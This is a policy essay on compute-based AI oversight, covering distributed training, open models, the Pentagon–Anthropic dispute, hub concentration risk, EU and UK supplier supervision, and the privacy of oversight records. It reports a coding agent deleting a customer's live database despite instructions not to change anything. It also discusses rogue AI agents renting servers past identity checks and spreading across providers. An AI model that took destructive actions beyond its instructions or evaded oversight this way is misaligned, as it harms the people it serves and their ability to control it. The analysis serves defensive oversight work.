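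**Spreading training over several sites** makes a project harder to find and shut down. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between a company that links its own data centres and volunteers who pool their computers over the internet. It warns that developers could also divide a training run into parts that each stay below a legal threshold. It considers export controls still relevant because someone has to supply the chips wherever they are.

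The volunteer projects are still small. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models, but that compute for such projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. At those rates, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Volunteers would have to find vastly more chips, so the trend may well slow. Companies' largest sites remain easy to see, as the satellite images of Horinger show.

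Once people have downloaded an openly published model, its developer can no longer withdraw the copies, check who has them or oversee how they are used. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. It also found that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within about a year. By then, cloud providers and export officials have little control over someone who wants to run one copy.

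A government can still oversee the training of an open model, because training one takes as many chips as training a closed model. It can also limit how many copies people run in data centres. But to prevent a dangerous ability from spreading, it has to act before the model's release, and it may have no authority over the developer if the model comes from another country.

Together, these trends weaken rules about individual training runs more than they weaken control over the total supply of chips. They also suggest that a government can use compute-based oversight to delay the spread of a new ability, but the delay may last only a year or two if developers publish comparable models.

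### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Companies that report on their customers or disclose their own failures have to trust the government to use the information for safety. They have less reason to volunteer it if they expect officials to use their powers for purposes other than safety. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raises this problem, although the Pentagon acted as a customer and did not use compute as leverage.

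Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude model for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the designation took effect five days later. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

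Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI (Fortune, 2026). Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, but found that it had gone much further, without first giving Anthropic a proper chance to respond. She also found that the evidence did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

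In September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation then under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as needed. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported stronger AI regulation.

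The government's argument has some merit, because a model becomes a chokepoint when a military builds its systems around it. The supplier gains the power to decide what those systems will do, and the military has good reason to avoid that. At the hearing in May, two of the judges also suggested that AI's unpredictability justified caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern would apply to other companies' models too, so it is a weaker reason for excluding Anthropic in particular.

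Anthropic's supporters object that a supplier who openly states its terms is different from a saboteur. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. This makes the danger look less urgent, though replacing a model already in use takes time.

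The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but they disagree about why the Pentagon acted. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

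The designation's effect on trust is harder to date than the designation itself. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns of greater uncertainty for government contractors. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, supported Anthropic in court, so its warning is better evidence of what the industry fears than of what companies have done. Anthropic itself still told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses that its models found, even though it was suing the government.

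The history of SWIFT suggests that a government can repair some of the damage by accepting outside checks. The European Parliament approved data sharing with the US Treasury only once Europol could check American requests.

### When a temporary advantage is worth using

Leverage that will weaken anyway may be worth using while it lasts. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would still benefit from having far more compute if it used that advantage strategically. The Council on Foreign Relations argues similarly for keeping the export controls while Huawei remains so far behind.

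Whether this is right depends on what the government would lose by acting now. Let *B* be the total benefit of using the lever today and *R* the cost of any retaliation. Let *p* be the probability of a later emergency that calls for the lever, and *W* the value of having it work then. Finally, let *d* be how much today's use reduces the chance that it will work. Acting now is worthwhile if

*B* > *R* + *p* × *d* × *W*

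Suppose *B* is 20, *R* is 10, *p* is 30% and *W* is 80. If using the lever now would lower its chance of working later by 50 percentage points, the right-hand side is 10 + 12 = 22, which is more than *B*, so the government should wait. If better algorithms and Chinese chips would have weakened the lever anyway, using it now might lower that chance by only 10 points. The right-hand side is then 12.4, which is less than *B*, so the government should act.

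The government benefits most if it can achieve something lasting before the advantage disappears. A two-year delay in the spread of models that can break into company networks would be much more valuable if banks and software suppliers used the time to repair their systems. The government also has to limit the damage from retaliation, for instance by stockpiling rare earths before it tightens controls on chips.

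Farrell doubts that the American strategy met these conditions. In Programmable Mutter, he argues that the strategy was a bet that the United States would be first to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Losing some leverage over China would hardly matter if such a system could improve itself and speed up the rest of science. But Farrell did not believe that it was close, and if it was far off, the United States would have given up leverage for little.

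AI advanced quickly after he wrote this, which weakens his doubt about timing. His doubt that governments can control future technologies as well as the strategy assumed has held up better, because efficient training and open models have continued to spread abilities that the controls were meant to keep scarce. The case for using a temporary advantage is therefore strongest when the aim is narrow and has a deadline, such as giving defenders time to fix a known weakness, and much weaker when the aim is to keep another country permanently behind.

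## Securing hubs that are also used for oversight

Delaying the spread of a dangerous AI ability helps only if the companies that run hubs use the time to protect them. One protection is to have more hubs, so that losing one does less damage, but a government can oversee AI more easily if it has only a few companies to watch.

### One hub or several

Suppose *k* equal hubs share a network's traffic, and attackers have a probability *p* of compromising each hub in a given year, independently of the others. On average the network loses a share *p* of its traffic, whatever *k* is, because each added hub is another target but every target then carries less. The number of hubs does affect how the losses are spread:

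chance of losing everything = *p*ᵏ

chance of losing at least one hub = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 2%, going from one hub to five cuts the chance of losing everything from 2% to about 3 in a billion. It also raises the chance of losing at least one hub from 2% to 9.6%.

For a service such as payments, five hubs are usually better than one. If one of the five fails, the others can take over some of its work, but if all five fail, nobody gets paid. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the share of hubs lost, so that losing one hub in five does 1/25 of the harm of losing them all. The average harm with five hubs is then about a fifth of the average harm with one.

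Storing secrets at five hubs can be riskier than storing them at one. If each hub holds a copy of the same file, a thief needs to break into only one of them, and the risk of theft is 9.6% instead of 2%.

Identity checks have the same problem. If each cloud provider has an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting a rogue AI agent as a customer, an agent that can try five providers has a 41% chance of renting a server, compared with 10% if there is only one. Concentration therefore makes AI easier to oversee but a total failure more likely.

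### Shared software and thinly spread inspectors

Five hubs are much less safe than they look if they share a component. Suppose all five run the same security program, and there is a 0.5% chance each year that attackers find a flaw in it that lets them into every hub. Even if each hub's total risk is still 2%, the chance of losing all five is 0.5%, more than a million times higher than if the hubs were independent. Adding more hubs that run the same program cannot bring that chance below 0.5%.

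More hubs also take more staff to supervise. A supervisor with 50 inspectors can send all of them to a single hub, but only 10 to each of five hubs. The last row of the table assumes that this thinner supervision raises each hub's risk from 2% to 3%.

| Arrangement | Average share lost | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing at least one hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | 2% | 2% | 2% |
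| Five independent hubs | 2% | 3 in a billion | 9.6% |
| Five hubs with a shared program | 2% | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Five independent hubs, less supervision | 3% | 24 in a billion | 14.1% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and a small hub might be a less tempting target. But they suggest that replacing shared components can reduce the risk of total failure more than adding hubs can.

The British payments company Form3 shows how hard it is to remove every shared component. It runs its service on several cloud providers at once, so it could probably have kept working through an outage like Amazon's in 2025. But an error in Form3's own software could still affect the service on every provider, as CrowdStrike's faulty file affected computers with otherwise unrelated owners.

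AI models can be shared components too. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a European Central Bank paper which found that financial firms using the same AI technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different tasks, such as detecting fraud and assessing borrowers.

Attacks account for a minority of failures. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, of which fewer than 10% involved cybersecurity, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*. Most of the incidents had little or no effect on customers. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that outside suppliers caused a third of the failures.

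### The EU's rules for critical suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risks and lets financial authorities directly supervise the firms' most important technology suppliers. In November 2025, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets named 19 such suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

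ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the authorities chose which suppliers to designate. They started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then considered how much the financial system depended on each supplier, whether the supplier supported critical work, and how easily customers could replace it. The last criterion is close to Fishman's substitution test for a chokepoint. According to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), supervision has been fully operational since January 2026.

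One of the three authorities leads the supervision of each supplier, with its own examination team. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to how the supplier installs repairs or uses subcontractors. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The fines stop after six months, so they total at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover.

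A supplier that rejects a recommendation does not face these fines. It has 60 days to accept the advice or explain why it won't, and the authority can publicly name it if the explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That would also hurt the banks, and DORA requires the authorities to consider this and give the banks time to adjust. The threat is therefore least credible against the suppliers that are hardest for banks to replace.

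DORA also gives EU officials limited power abroad. They can inspect a data centre in Virginia only if the supplier consents and the American authorities do not object. Financial firms can keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year, but the people and systems that matter may be elsewhere. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the EU would have over American cloud companies.

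Supervision of this kind is also slow. The lead authority has three months after an inspection to issue recommendations, and the supplier then has 60 days to respond. AI models, by contrast, can turn a known flaw into a working attack within hours. DORA can help suppliers prepare for an attack but is of little use for directing the response to one. In December 2026 Clancy reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers to the threat from AI.

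### The UK's rules for critical third parties

Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury did not name any until July 2026. The first four were companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

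The Treasury makes these decisions, generally on the advice of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The three then supervise the suppliers jointly. Unlike the EU authorities, which mainly make recommendations, they can make and enforce rules for these suppliers, according to the government's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

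Suppliers must show each year how they comply (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). They must also report major incidents, test their resilience and practise responding to emergencies, sometimes with their customers (Financial Reporter, *FCA and Bank of England agree new rules for third parties*). Regulators can ask for a special review to collect information from inside a supplier, as they already do with financial firms (Claims Journal, 2024).

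The regulators can supervise only the services that matter to the financial system, not a cloud company's work for hospitals or AI laboratories. The government also expects to designate few suppliers, which keeps supervision affordable but could leave out a small company whose software is inside many larger suppliers' products.

Under DORA, suppliers pay the full cost of their supervision, while Britain is still deciding how to charge them. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that a consultation is open until 19 January 2027. Suppliers may pass these fees on to their customers, so banks could end up paying for the supervision of the hubs they use.

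### Whether these rules cover AI developers

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials said such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that there is no timetable, although AI companies have expressed interest in joining. DORA allows suppliers to apply for designation. They may find it easier to deal with one supervisor than to answer the same questions from hundreds of banks.

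In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* notes that after the first four designations, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said only that there might "come a time" to consider specific AI firms. The same article cites a forecast, from a review for the FCA, that much of financial services' critical infrastructure will run on AI by 2030.

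Supervisors already have some indirect access to AI developers. If a bank uses a model through a designated cloud company, supervisors can examine the cloud service and, under DORA, ask about its subcontractors. They cannot use the same powers to inspect a developer that has not been designated itself. From 18 March 2027, financial firms will have to report more about their suppliers, which should make it easier for British regulators to spot shared dependencies.

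Even if the authorities designated an AI developer, they would mainly check whether its service to financial firms was secure and reliable. A model can run without interruption and still pursue goals its developer did not intend, so supervisors would also need to test how it behaves.

### Protective measures and how well they have worked

In their joint statement of May 2026, the British authorities urged financial firms to repair flaws faster, track suppliers' software and plan for recovery, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. The ECB paper similarly recommends mapping dependencies on AI and cloud companies and arranging fallbacks with different providers and in different regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

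Jackson gives a commercial reason to pay for such measures. If AI accidents are common, a company's advantage depends on the benefit that remains after it pays for those accidents, so one that recovers well could eventually overtake one that adopted AI earlier. He argues from hypothetical scenarios rather than data, but the costs of past outages make the argument plausible.

The most thorough way to recover from an attack is to wipe the computers and reinstall everything from copies that the attacker could not reach. Maersk had to do this in 2017, and it took ten days. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover if an attack damaged the databases of their main systems, and 28 of them carried out an actual recovery test. The ECB concluded that banks had plans but needed to improve them. A large cloud provider cannot easily practise a complete rebuild, because it would have to interrupt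 its customers' service. Reinstalling software may also fail to remove an intruder who has altered the firmware.

Engineers also need a backup channel to reach the machines they are repairing. It is useful only if it does not depend on the system it is meant to rescue, which companies can check by switching off the main system in a drill. When Facebook's network failed in October 2021, its backup channel was down too. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, and the outage lasted about six hours. Two months after the Rogers outage of 2022, Canada's main telecoms companies agreed to help one another in emergencies, including by carrying a failed rival's calls.

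Requiring several people to approve a dangerous action protects against one corrupt or careless employee. This safeguard failed at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, when thieves stole about $1.5 billion. In another common-mode failure, the approvers all relied on the same outside software to see what they were approving, and the thieves had tampered with it. Approvers would be more independent if they checked the details in different systems. Approval also takes time, so it suits rare actions such as shutting down a data centre better than the thousands of routine decisions an AI agent makes every day.

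For routine decisions, it is more practical to limit what an agent can do. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it not to change anything. Replit then began separating customers' live databases from the ones its agent used for development, which limited what the agent could reach instead of relying on it to follow instructions. Such limits protect against both mistakes and misaligned goals, but they also make the agent less useful, so companies will be tempted to loosen them.

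Monitoring records should be separate from the controls that operate a system, so that whoever takes over one does not automatically get the other. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity, and used its systems to create false ones. DigiNotar kept many of its logs on the same servers, and investigators found signs of tampering. Browser makers now require new certificates to appear in public logs, whose operators can record a certificate but can't create one that browsers will trust. Similarly, a server that only checks the locations of AI chips avoids much of the dispute over disabling them remotely.

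These examples mostly test the measures against accidents and human attackers. DORA also requires the most important financial firms to let friendly hackers attack their live systems, usually at least every three years. Eurofi's summary of a March 2026 seminar suggests extending such tests to other critical sectors, and one industry speaker wanted frequent drills that include senior managers. There is least public evidence on how well the measures would work together against a misaligned AI agent that already had a legitimate account at a hub. A test would need to give the agent realistic permissions and check both whether the controls stopped it and whether staff noticed what it was doing.

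### Oversight records as a target

Separating the records from the controls does not protect the people the records describe. Identity checks produce copies of passports and records of addresses, which are valuable to thieves. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said criminals had bribed customer support workers to steal data on about 69,000 customers, including images of identity documents. Coinbase had collected those documents partly because the law required it.

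Systems built for lawful surveillance attract spies too. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into several American telecoms companies. They stole call records and copied some information that investigators had requested under court orders.

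A government can also misuse records without anyone breaking in. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies gave US intelligence copies of most international telegrams that passed through them. The programme was meant to collect foreign intelligence, but the National Security Agency later also searched international communications for the names of civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. A Senate investigation exposed this in 1975.

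Compute records reveal less than telegrams, but a government could still use them to learn that an opposition party or a newspaper had suddenly rented a lot of computing capacity. An AI model provider's records are far more sensitive, since they may contain the text of people's questions. Rules that give officials access to one kind of record should therefore not automatically cover the other.

Heim and colleagues propose limiting records to the largest compute customers. As training becomes more efficient, however, a government would have to monitor more customers or miss more of the models it cares about.

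Another possible limit is to delete records after a fixed time. Deleted data cannot be stolen or misused, but investigators sometimes need old records. Anthropic discovered one of the break-ins by its models about seven months after it happened, so a six-month limit might have erased the evidence. The agreement that gives the US Treasury access to SWIFT data sets a five-year limit on how long it can keep data it has not extracted in a search. That is long enough for most investigations, but it also gives a later government with different aims time to use the data.

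Providers could also keep the records themselves and give officials only what they need for a particular case. A thief who broke into one provider would then get only that provider's records, whereas if five agencies each held a complete copy, a break-in at any of them would expose everything. But investigators looking for an AI agent that has spread over several providers would have to ask each one separately, which could delay the search.

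Outside approval can stop officials from asking for too much, but only if the reviewer has enough information to refuse. Europol has had to check American requests for SWIFT data since 2010. In 2011 its data protection supervisors reported that the first written requests had been too vague to check properly, yet Europol had approved them all. American officials had given some of the details only orally. Review also takes time, and an AI system could be spreading while officials wait. An emergency exception would avoid the delay, but officials could misuse it unless they had to justify each use to a court afterwards.
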